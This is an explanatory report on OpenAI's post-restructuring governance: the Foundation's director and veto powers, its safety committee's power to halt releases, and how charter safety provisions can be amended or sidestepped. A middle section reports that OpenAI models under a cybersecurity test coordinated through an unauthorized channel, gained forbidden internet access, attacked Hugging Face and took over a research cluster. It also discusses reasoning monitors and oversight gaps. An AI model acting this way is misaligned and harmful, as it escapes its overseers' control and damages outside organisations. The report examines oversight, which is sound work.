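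Two-thirds is a high bar while the Foundation keeps its stake. When the restructuring closed, OpenAI put the Foundation's holding at 26%, Microsoft's at roughly 27%, and that of employees, former employees and other investors at 47%. Suppose that votes follow ownership and that the Foundation opposes a removal. If the Foundation has a fraction s of all votes, the fraction of the other votes needed to remove a director is:

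(2/3) / (1 − s) = 0.667 / 0.74 ≈ 90%

Microsoft could block the removal by siding with the Foundation, since together they would have 53% of the votes. But the investors would need a smaller share of the non-Foundation votes if the Foundation sold shares or the company issued new ones to others. They would need 74% of those votes if the Foundation held 10% of the total, and 67% if it held none.

Investors who removed a director would not gain a seat, because the Foundation would choose the replacement. The company's board had seven members after the restructuring, so investors could have dismissed two in a year. The power mainly lets them punish individual directors. A director who wanted to delay a lucrative model might worry about being removed, even if the replacement would probably vote the same way.

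The 90% figure depends on every percentage point of ownership carrying the same vote. Not For Private Gain treats the Foundation's 26% as voting stock. But the charter has several classes of stock, and the MOU exempts Class B common stock from its restriction on new shares that can vote in director elections. The exemption would have little purpose unless Class B carried some vote in those elections, and other classes may not. If Microsoft's shares had no vote on removal, the Foundation would have 26 of the remaining 73 points, or 36%, and could block any removal alone. If the Foundation's shares had no vote, the other stockholders would need only two-thirds of their votes.

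The company also changed the rule for dismissing its chief executive. The October 2025 bylaws require the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The article relies on an analysis by David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk.

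The effect of this rule depends on the size of the board. Altman is the only employee on it, so dismissing him takes the votes of two-thirds of the other directors. On a board of seven, that is four votes, the same as a simple majority of the whole board. On a board of nine, it is six votes instead of five. The Foundation's board could also get around the rule by replacing directors who refused to dismiss the chief executive.

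### What the Foundation can veto

Item 7 of the MOU lists six things that OpenAI Group cannot do without the Foundation's prior written approval:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend Article III of its charter, which states the mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create or issue other stock that can vote in director elections, apart from certain Class B shares
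- change the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the holder of Class N

According to Not For Private Gain, Article III also contains the mission-only clause, so the veto over that article protects both the clause and the mission statement. The veto over voting stock prevents the company from creating a rival class of shares that could elect its own directors.

These vetoes protect the structure but do not cover most of the company's business. Under item 7, the Foundation cannot veto a training budget, a military contract, a lobbying campaign or an ordinary deal with a supplier. If such a decision raises a safety issue, the Foundation has to act through its committee. Otherwise, it can only pressure or replace the directors it appointed.

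The vetoes last only as long as the Foundation holds its Class N stock. Under the MOU, the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock, and its members would have to justify giving it up under their duty to the mission.

### The committee that can halt a release

The SSC is the Foundation's most direct means of control. Item 9 of the MOU gives it oversight of safety practices in model development and deployment. Under item 11, it can require safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems".

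Item 11 lets the committee halt a release even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it. Management therefore can't defeat a halt by showing that the model met OpenAI's published standards.

Item 9 also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could be stronger than a power to halt, because the company would have to delay a release if the committee had not finished its review. With only a power to halt, the committee would have to meet and vote in time to stop the release. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the committee could take time to resolve ambiguities, which suggests that a release would wait, but that depends on the contract's unpublished wording.

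The MOU also leaves unclear how far the committee can control a model before release. The committee's oversight covers development, so the "mitigation measures" it can require might include stopping a training run or a dangerous test. But the MOU describes these measures as "up to and including" halting a release, which is the strongest measure it names. A company lawyer could argue that the committee therefore can't stop training or testing, while the committee could reply that the phrase limits how severe a measure can be, not when it can be imposed. This matters because models can do harm before release, as OpenAI's did when they hacked Hugging Face during testing.

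The committee's chair must sit on the Foundation's board and not on the company's. The first chair under the MOU is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. He may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer, and he must receive all the information that the company's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they are given.

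This does not fully solve the problem the directors complained of in 2023, when they felt they could not rely on what management told them. Item 10 entitles Kolter only to information that reaches the company's board. If managers keep a worrying test result from the board, item 10 does not require them to show it to him.

### Staff, models and separate directors

Another weakness in 2023 was that the nonprofit had no organization of its own. Item 13 is meant to help with this. Under a Support and Services Agreement, OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff, research, models and technical tools it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If they disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides. The company cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent.

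On paper this is a strong right. The committee could ask for engineers to rerun a safety test, for example, and the company would have to supply them. But the company whose model they were checking would still decide their pay and promotion. The Foundation would need its own staff or outside experts to get a fully independent opinion.

The Foundation's directors are not very independent of the company either. Of the eight directors at the time of the restructuring, all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. As Foundation directors, these seven must serve its mission, but on the company's board they must usually balance the mission against stockholders' interests. Item 21 requires annual training on the difference, which the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

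Item 14 requires that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. With eight directors, that would still have left six on both boards, enough to control the Foundation.

The states worded this requirement differently. California's MOU refers to "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee's chair ("NFP" is the nonprofit Foundation), which could mean that someone already on the Foundation's board had to leave the company's board. Delaware requires only that two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair, stay off the company's board. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reported that OpenAI had not yet designated a second such director, and that two directors appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards.

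In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026), a former Anthropic trustee, announced that month that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. If he serves only on those two bodies, his appointment satisfies Delaware's wording. It satisfies California's only if "current" means a director in office at the deadline, rather than one in office when OpenAI signed the MOU.

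### Reports and notice to the states

The MOU sets no measures of progress for OpenAI Group's annual public report on its mission, so the company can choose them. The state gets better access than the public, because members of a Foundation committee must be available to meet the California Attorney General's staff twice a year, and senior company managers must be available to meet them every quarter.

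The Foundation must also give California at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change in control of the company, a change to the mission, a material reduction in its Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The Attorney General can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. A notice that leaves out required information does not count as filed, so the 21 days do not begin until the notice is complete.

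The MOU does not let the Attorney General forbid the change, but the notice gives the state three weeks to object privately, threaten a lawsuit or ask a court to intervene. The list does not clearly cover an amendment that removes the mission-only clause but leaves the mission itself unchanged, although removing the clause would contradict another item of the MOU.

### Where each power sits

| Power | Main legal basis | Is the text public? |
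|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors | Charter | Yes |
| Vetoes over changes to the structure | Charter, with further detail in other documents | Partly |
| Mission-only clause | Charter | Yes |
| SSC's oversight and power to halt releases | Written consent of the nonprofit's board, September 15, 2024 | Only the extracts in the MOU |
| SSC's approval right over the company | Contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group | No |
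| Access to staff and models | Support and Services Agreement, a contract | No |
| Second director on the Foundation's board only | Agreements with the states | Yes |
| Annual public report | Agreements with the states | Yes |
| Notice of major changes | Agreements with the states | Yes |

The power to halt a release, which matters most in an emergency, rests on a resolution and a contract that would be easy to change if the states were not involved. The Foundation's board wrote the resolution and could rewrite it. The contract is between two organizations with nearly the same directors, who could agree to weaken it. The MOU makes such changes harder because OpenAI promised California that the committee "has and will continue to have" its authority, and the Foundation must give advance notice of any material change to that authority. The Attorney General must also receive the contract and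 any material amendments.

California can therefore read the terms that the public can't. This access protects the halting power only as long as the state pays attention and is willing to act.

### Does OpenAI have to follow the OpenAI Charter?

The OpenAI Charter is not part of the certificate of incorporation, so its pledge to stop competing with a safer project and assist it binds the company only through the agreements with the states, if at all. Not For Private Gain says the states required the company to "adopt" the Charter, but Item 4 of the California MOU only requires the company to "publish" it, and adds that it describes the principles the company will use to carry out its mission.

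Read narrowly, item 4 only requires OpenAI to keep the document on its website. The document was still there in September 2026, with the pledge included. Delaware's announcement supports a broader reading, because it describes the company "using the principles" to carry out the mission. A lawyer in the Delaware Attorney General's office called the document one of the state's key concessions, according to a Financial Times report that Not For Private Gain quotes.

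If a careful rival came close to AGI and OpenAI kept racing, California would have trouble proving a breach from the word "publish" alone. Delaware could argue that OpenAI had promised to use its principles and was ignoring one of them. OpenAI could answer that a general commitment to principles does not dictate a particular decision, or that the rival was not careful enough to qualify. A court would probably hesitate to order one company to help another on such uncertain terms.

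The pledge could still influence how directors interpret the mission. If they treated the race as a safety issue, they would have to consider only the mission when deciding it, and the OpenAI Charter is good evidence that the mission can sometimes require OpenAI to stop competing. But the MOU does not expressly give the SSC power to order the company to assist a competitor.

### The 26% stake and the warrant

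The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the closing. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares this could bring, but in its tax filing the Foundation valued its equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and separate rights to OpenAI shares, presumably the warrant, at $26.8 billion, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

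Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed. It describes the target as a tenfold price increase within 15 years, which would give the Foundation a reason to want rapid growth and might bias the SSC when it reviews a release. By OpenAI's own account, however, the price is measured when the warrant expires, after 15 years. If that is right, the Foundation gains nothing by reaching the target early, and a disaster in year 14 could wipe out the reward.

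Even then, the share price would have to grow by an average of about 16.6% a year. The warrant may also reward risk. Suppose a cautious plan would leave the share price at nine times its starting level, while a gamble has an even chance of taking it to eighteen times or to zero. The Foundation's ordinary shares are worth the same on average either way, but the warrant pays only if the gamble succeeds.

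The ordinary shares are probably the larger source of pressure. At the end of 2025, a 10% fall in the share price would have cost the Foundation $14 billion, more than half the value of its share rights. The mission-only clause binds the company's directors, and the Foundation's directors have their own duty to the mission, so neither group should let such a loss decide a safety question, though both would know about it.

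### Did the public get a good deal?

Not For Private Gain called the result "inherently contrary" to OpenAI's charitable mission, but much better than the December 2024 plan. The main improvements were the mission-only clause, the committee's approval right and the Foundation's power over directors. The nonprofit's stake also grew. Reports in January 2025 had put the proposed stake at about $30 billion, or 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used.

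The group saw serious losses compared with the structure before 2025. The nonprofit no longer manages the whole business, and the mission comes first only on safety and security. The restructuring also abolished the caps on investors' profits, so the nonprofit lost its claim to all profits above those caps. Transformer reports Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate that a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half of the new company.

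OpenAI had also reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded it from the technology that Microsoft could use. Under the new terms, Microsoft can use OpenAI's models, including any AGI, through 2032. The SSC could halt OpenAI's release of an AGI, but the nonprofit has lost its broader right to decide whether anyone should sell it.

The group's view of state oversight is more mixed. The attorneys general supervise the nonprofit, so they have less authority over the company now that the nonprofit controls less of it. But they can now enforce specific promises and ask questions at regular meetings, which could make their oversight more active.

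OpenAI's chair, by contrast, argues in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit kept control and gained "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". As the company grows, the Foundation will have more to spend on its causes, starting with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. OpenAI defends the overlap between the boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance".

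The money is a gain, since the old nonprofit had very little to spend and its claim on profits above the caps might never have paid out. The argument for shared directors is weaker. Directors who know the company well may make better-informed decisions, but a safety veto is useful mainly when the Foundation and the company disagree. If the same people sit on both boards, using the veto means overruling a plan they may have approved in their other role.

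Taylor also calls the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". OpenAI's Foundation does have broader formal powers than Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Foundation appoints every director, while the Trust elects four of seven, and a Foundation committee can halt a release, which the Trust cannot do. But Anthropic's trustees do not sit on the company's board, and neither they nor the Trust profits when the company's shares rise.

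## Has OpenAI's safety committee restrained the company?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has delayed some of OpenAI's models. Its chair testified to two formal delays and to others caused by the committee's questions. But the company's most serious known safety failure since the restructuring happened during testing, before any release, and there is no public sign that the committee knew about the early warnings.

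OpenAI does not publish the committee's decisions, so the evidence consists mainly of court testimony, the company's own statements and its critics' research.

### Two formal delays

Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He added that the committee had met no pushback.

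The informal delays may be more encouraging, because they suggest that the company waits for the committee to finish before releasing a model, as it must if the committee has a real right of approval. Even Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, rated OpenAI compliant on the committee's power to halt releases.

The public does not know which models the committee delayed, when, why or for how long. In September 2024, OpenAI gave the committee authority to delay releases, so the delays may predate the restructuring of October 2025. Fortune (2025) also reported Kolter's view that the agreements with the states largely confirmed the committee's existing role. His testimony therefore shows that the committee has used its power, but not that the 2025 provisions strengthened the committee.

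The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, because it could mean either that OpenAI respects its safety committee or that the committee has asked only for delays that did little harm to the business. The evidence of restraint would be stronger if the committee had held back a model while a competitor was about to launch a similar one. Kolter also spoke of requests, and although the committee can require a delay, it is not known to have imposed one that management opposed.

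In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI denied the claim. It is unknown whether the committee had raised any concerns about the model.

### Who decides on a release

Stokel-Walker explains that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling severe risks, chief executive Sam Altman or someone he designates ordinarily makes the release decision, rather than the committee. An internal Safety Advisory Group first assesses the model's risks and safeguards and, according to OpenAI (2025), makes recommendations to leadership. Company leaders then brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and the committee can step in.

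The committee reviews a model late, after company staff have chosen the tests, interpreted the results and often prepared a launch. Committee members can ask for more data, as Kolter said they do, but they have to notice what is missing. OpenAI promises to brief the committee only on "major" releases, so a smaller update might not reach it.

The published framework dates from April 2025, before the restructuring. Not For Private Gain points out that it does not mention the committee's power to require safeguards, or even that the Foundation and the company are now separate organizations. The committee's contract with the company may fill these gaps, but it is secret.

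Models still in testing are a harder problem, because a process built around releases may not bring them to the committee's attention. The Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally, but the newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, the one backed by penalties, mainly covers models released to outsiders. It covers internal models only in some cases, and then only for the risk that they evade human oversight.

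### What OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test. They ran as many separate "agents", each working on its own task. METR and Redwood Research, two independent groups that OpenAI asked to investigate, reported that about 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages through an unauthorized channel and that 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

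OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. The timeline below combines Forlini's report, Not For Private Gain's research and OpenAI's own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the models did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Began leaving messages for one another during training | Did not yet notice |
| Late May | Gained forbidden access to the internet | One team saw some of this activity, but the company did not grasp its significance |
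| June 27 | Continued their suspicious activity | Responders linked it to the cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required" |
| July 4–5 | Overloaded an internal service until it failed | Opened a security incident, closed some gaps and began repairs |
| July 7–8 | Regained access to the internet | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| July 11–13 | Carried out the main attack on Hugging Face | Did not notice |
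| July 16–17 | Were still active inside OpenAI's own network | Contacted Hugging Face, which had just disclosed the attack, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19–21 | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert, traced the attack to OpenAI's own models and disclosed it |

Not For Private Gain concludes that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. Models from Anthropic and Meta had also broken into other organizations' systems during tests, but the group says only OpenAI had discovered its problem early and then failed to fix it.

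OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what the messages between agents meant. The company had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

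If the people leading the response did not have this information, the committee probably did not either. Kolter is entitled to the safety information that reaches OpenAI's board, but the warnings of May and June seem to have stopped well below board level. OpenAI has not publicly said whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, and Not For Private Gain could not determine whether anyone had.

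Not knowing that the test was going wrong would partly excuse the committee for not stopping it. But the committee's job includes reviewing the company's safety processes, and it could have required staff to report any escape from a test environment directly to it. If such a rule existed, either staff did not follow it or the committee did not act on what it learned.

### What happened after the attack

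The committee was involved once the attack became public. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that it was regularly briefing the committee on new restrictions and their effects, and that the committee was overseeing the company's review. It also promised to discuss the completed review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group.

As precautions, the company then withdrew the main model involved from research use and paused reinforcement learning, one kind of training, for its latest models intended for release. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning during much of its training and testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, associates this monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the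 alarm is false.

These steps restrained the company, but it is unclear whether the committee had much to do with them. OpenAI describes the pause as its own decision. On August 26 it reported that its largest planned training run was still on hold. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI restarted its largest run two days later. Nobody has disclosed whether the committee approved the restart, or whether OpenAI thought it needed the committee's approval.

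The independent investigation does not establish who was responsible. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only July 7 to July 13, which leaves out the late-May sighting, the June decision to continue and the first repairs. METR praised OpenAI for giving it access to staff and about 1,300 records of agents' activity, but METR's work concerned the models' behavior, so the account of what managers knew comes mostly from OpenAI. A committee overseeing the review could have pressed for a wider outside inquiry, but the public would not know if it did so privately.

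There is a stronger case that the committee should have acted sooner on the Preparedness Framework. The framework commits OpenAI to review it at least once a year and to update it before any model reaches the "critical" level of capability, for which it sets out no specific safeguards. OpenAI announced a rewrite on August 18, after the attack and early signs that its Astra model might reach that level. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on September 1, confirmed that the model had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had still not updated the framework by then and does not appear to have published a new version since.

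OpenAI did slow down, pausing some of Astra's training and testing until they met stricter security requirements. But it was devising safeguards for a critical model after building one, as Not For Private Gain complains. The committee's members could see this gap without inside information, because the framework is public and they knew the company was building more capable models. If they pressed for an earlier update to the framework, they did not get one.

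### How the committee compares with published designs

In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) list five choices that determine how much an oversight body can reduce risk: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, whether its decisions are binding, and its resources. They also stress that part-time directors rely on management for information. The SSC has more formal power than most of the bodies they discuss, but its members have little time and few known resources.

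| Criterion | What the SSC has | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Oversight of safety in developing and releasing models | Nobody outside can tell which decisions count as safety issues |
| Selection | Members from the Foundation's board, led by a chair who is not on the company's board | Most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board |
| Information | Briefings on major releases, and an observer at the company's board meetings | Staff may fail to pass warnings upward |
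| Resources | A right to the company's staff and tools | No publicly known staff of its own |
| Binding power | Authority to require safeguards and halt releases | No known use against management's wishes |

The main advantage of Kolter's committee is that its decisions are binding. Schuett and colleagues describe how the taser maker Axon announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned, as they had no other way to stop the company. Kolter's committee could forbid a dangerous release, so its members would not have to resign over one.

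The scope of the committee's mandate is less certain. In February 2026 OpenAI signed a contract with the Pentagon, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed it. The answer would help show whether the company treats military uses as a safety question or as ordinary sales.

The committee's clearest weakness is its lack of resources. Schuett and colleagues warn that reviewing a company's risk management takes a lot of time, and that a part-time body may not be able to do it properly. The committee consists entirely of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that anyone is employed to help them. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, but Not For Private Gain says they were for grants and general operations. By September the Foundation still had no chief executive.

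Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about whether the nonprofit employed safety researchers, so he may not have meant to describe the committee's work. But if other directors also see safety as the company's job, they are unlikely to give the committee a large staff.

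OpenAI can reply that the committee does not need to duplicate the company's safety teams because it can call on them, but this depends on those teams still existing. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

### Who sits on the committee

When the committee became independent of management in September 2024, its members were Kolter; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. All except Kolter also sit on the company's board. D'Angelo showed he was willing to confront management when he and three other directors dismissed Altman in 2023, but Quora is a major OpenAI customer.

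In September 2026, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties of this kind. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Ellen Aprill, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, thinks the 2025 agreements are better than the original plan. But she says of directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

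Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation's board and the committee on September 9. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, says he and Kolter are the only two of the Foundation's eleven directors who do not sit on the company's board. It notes that he joined only weeks before the states' deadline, during an uproar over safety, and suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity.

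Christiano's appointment gives the committee a second member who understands the technology and owes no duty to the company's stockholders. He is also unusually worried about AI, estimating a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over it within a year, and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said his decision to join was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the issues.

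Christiano cannot halt a model alone. If the four original members remain and the committee decides by majority, he and Kolter have two of the five votes and need a third from a director who also sits on the company's board. Christiano asked the public to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee's decisions are secret, so its own work is hard to judge that way.

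### Outside assessors

The committee may soon get better information from people outside OpenAI. On September 12, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment, starting in early December, in which the nonprofit research lab will check how well OpenAI's tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to the safety committee, which will receive the lab's complete findings. OpenAI may ask for redactions in the public version, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee could therefore learn about a dangerous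 unreleased model without the public being told.

The assessors still depend on OpenAI, which decides whether Transluce gets any additional access it requests and must approve the staff it sends. Transluce writes that the arrangement is not comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organizations but agrees that the program falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

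Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). These are serious limits because employees were the first to see signs of trouble in May. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

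METR's assignment is the most relevant to the problem behind the July attack. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. If a similar assessment had been under way in May, outsiders might have recognized what the messages between agents meant. They would still have needed a quick way to alert the committee, because a report published months later would not have stopped the tests.

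### The dismissed safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Korbak as METR's technical contact.

They addressed their response, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the SSC, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory body. In it, they deny being the source of a press leak, and Wang says she opened an executive's sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. They argue that OpenAI was still developing its policies for working with outside investigators at the time, and that they had tried to follow the existing rules. They ask the company to keep its promise on outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor models' reasoning, and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

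The letter does not accuse the committee of any part in the dismissals, and there is no public evidence that the committee approved or reviewed them. Balesni says he discussed some of his outside work with board members and senior executives, but does not say whether any of those board members were on the committee. Management normally sets the rules on handling sensitive information, but the committee would have good reason to look into a case involving people who had helped investigate the company's most serious incident.

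Schuett and colleagues suggest that an oversight body can act as a contact point for employees who see danger and fear retaliation, if those employees trust it. The SSC could benefit from such a channel, since there is no visible sign that it received the warnings of May and June through its formal right to information. The three researchers believe their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, staff may be slower to bring the next warning to the committee, even if they have a direct channel.

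## How can these provisions be amended, removed or left without effect?

Directors and stockholders can often avoid a safety provision without breaching it, by amending it, merging the company into another one, or leaving it unused. Delaware's default rules protect a special share's voting rights fairly well, but protect a safety purpose much less.

### Amending the charter

Stockholders cannot amend the charter by themselves, because section 242 lets them vote only on changes the board has proposed. Any class that would lose special rights also votes separately.

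Delaware's Supreme Court reads that last protection narrowly. In 2024 it ruled against holders of non-voting stock in Fox and Snap, who wanted a separate vote on amendments that shielded officers from some lawsuits. All stockholders had the right to sue officers, so losing it did not harm a special right of one class. A court would probably treat the deletion of a purpose clause the same way. The deletion would change every director's duties, but it would not take a vote away from the special share, so that share's holder would not get a separate vote on it.

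Anthropic has used this route itself, to make the change to its purpose clause that Willison found.

A charter can make a provision harder to amend by requiring a named party's consent, as OpenAI did when it gave the Foundation a veto over changes to the article that contains its mission. A charter can also require a supermajority vote. Section 242 requires the same supermajority to change that voting rule, so stockholders can't repeal an 85% requirement with 51% of the votes and then amend the provision it protects.

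### Merging the company or selling its business

A merger normally needs the approval of the board and a majority of the stock, and the merger agreement can rewrite the surviving company's charter. The separate class vote on charter amendments does not automatically apply to mergers. In 1989 Delaware's courts refused preferred stockholders of Warner Communications a class vote on its merger with Time, because the merger, not a charter amendment, changed their rights.

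Avatex, a holding company, had a better-drafted charter. It gave one class of preferred stock a vote on harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise", and the Delaware Supreme Court enforced those words in 1998. A special share without similar wording is vulnerable to a merger or similar transaction, however well the charter protects it against amendment.

Selling all or nearly all of a company's assets also requires a majority vote. But an AI developer's most valuable assets include its staff, who can leave without a vote. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, and paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection kept its charter and its stated public benefit, but much of its work on advanced models moved to Microsoft, whose charter states no public benefit.

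A charter can require consent before the company sells or licenses its most capable models, but it cannot stop employees from changing jobs. Anthropic's pre-listing charter required only advance notice to the Trust before some transfers, according to loops.

### Issuing new shares

A board can issue any stock the charter already authorizes. If the charter leaves the terms of some stock open, the board can also decide how many votes that stock carries. A large issue of voting stock can therefore weaken a safety-minded holder whose power depends on its share of the votes.

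A share with its own right to elect directors is safer from dilution, but the company could still enlarge the board. If a trust elected four of seven directors and the company added two seats for other stockholders to fill, the trust would have only four of nine and lose its majority. Anthropic deals with this in its prospectus by giving the Trust a majority of the authorized seats, not just a fixed number.

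Anthropic's founders gained their voting control through the new class of stock that The Information reported before the listing. Everyone else's share of the general vote fell by about half, so a stockholder with 10% of the Class A votes now has 4.99% of the total.

The timing mattered because Nasdaq does not let a listed company reduce its public stockholders' voting rights in this way. A founder who wants special shares should create them before the listing. Afterwards, the same rule makes it harder for anyone to create a rival class.

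### Giving up public benefit status

Until 2020, a Delaware public benefit corporation needed a two-thirds vote to become an ordinary company. It now needs only a majority, unless its charter sets a higher threshold. The change made the form more attractive to investors who might have worried about being unable to leave it, but it also weakened the commitment to public benefit.

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the Grok models, in Nevada in March 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. By May 2024, xAI had ended that status through a filing with the state. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time, alleging that it had abandoned its mission. xAI did not announce the change, which became widely known only in August 2025, when CNBC reported on the Nevada records.

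xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought the combined business in February 2026. By then xAI had no public benefit duty for a buyer to preserve or remove. A voting threshold would probably not have helped much, since Musk controlled the company. A duty to announce the change in advance would at least have let employees, customers and officials object.

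Under the default rules, six people could end Anthropic's public benefit status. On a full board of seven, the proposal would need four directors, who could be the three elected by the general vote and one of the Trust's directors. It would then need a majority of the stockholder vote. The founders' share would provide that by itself, and four founders decide how to vote it. The total is six rather than eight because Dario and Daniela Amodei are both founders and directors.

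A listed company must send stockholders a proxy statement before such a vote, which would give the Trust time to replace a director who had defected and have the new board withdraw the proposal. The employee check could delay this if the defector held the "designated" seat. A higher voting threshold, or a requirement for the Trust's consent, would be more reliable protection.

According to KSL, if the Trust's share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose". This safeguard doesn't stop the company from amending that purpose.

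### Moving to another state

A Delaware company can also switch to another state's law by converting into a company of that state. Since 2022 this has required a majority stockholder vote; before then, every stockholder had to agree. Tesla's stockholders voted to move to Texas in June 2024, a few months after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's pay package.

When a company reincorporates in another state, that state's law governs its directors' duties and who can sue over them. In 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court applied the lenient business judgment rule to TripAdvisor's decision to reincorporate in Nevada, although stockholders complained that Nevada law would protect its directors and controlling stockholder from lawsuits. A board that moved an AI developer for similar reasons could expect the court to apply the same rule.

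A charter can close this route by listing conversion alongside merger among the changes that need the special holder's consent. Requiring notice to officials may not be enough. OpenAI's Foundation must notify California before it agrees to move a headquarters out of the state, but a company can change its state of incorporation without moving its offices.

### Making agreements with stockholders

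A company can limit its board's power by contract without amending its charter. Moelis & Company, an investment bank, gave its founder a veto in such an agreement. A Delaware court struck down the veto in 2024, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the judgment in January 2026 because the stockholder who challenged the agreement had waited too long to sue.

Section 122(18) already allowed such promises by then. A developer could promise not to release a model without an outside evaluator's consent. It could also promise a large investor not to withdraw a model from sale for more than 30 days without the investor's consent. Directors would still owe their fiduciary duties, but breaking the contract could be expensive.

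Anthropic's earlier charters gave investors a power of this kind. According to loops, certain board decisions required the approval of either the director elected by preferred investors or at least 61% of all directors. The Trust's planned majority of three directors out of five would have fallen just short at 60%, and four out of seven is only 57%.

The list of decisions was in a private agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether it included, say, dismissing the chief executive. The rule was gone from the charter by September 2026, though according to loops, the investors' director probably still had some powers under the agreement.

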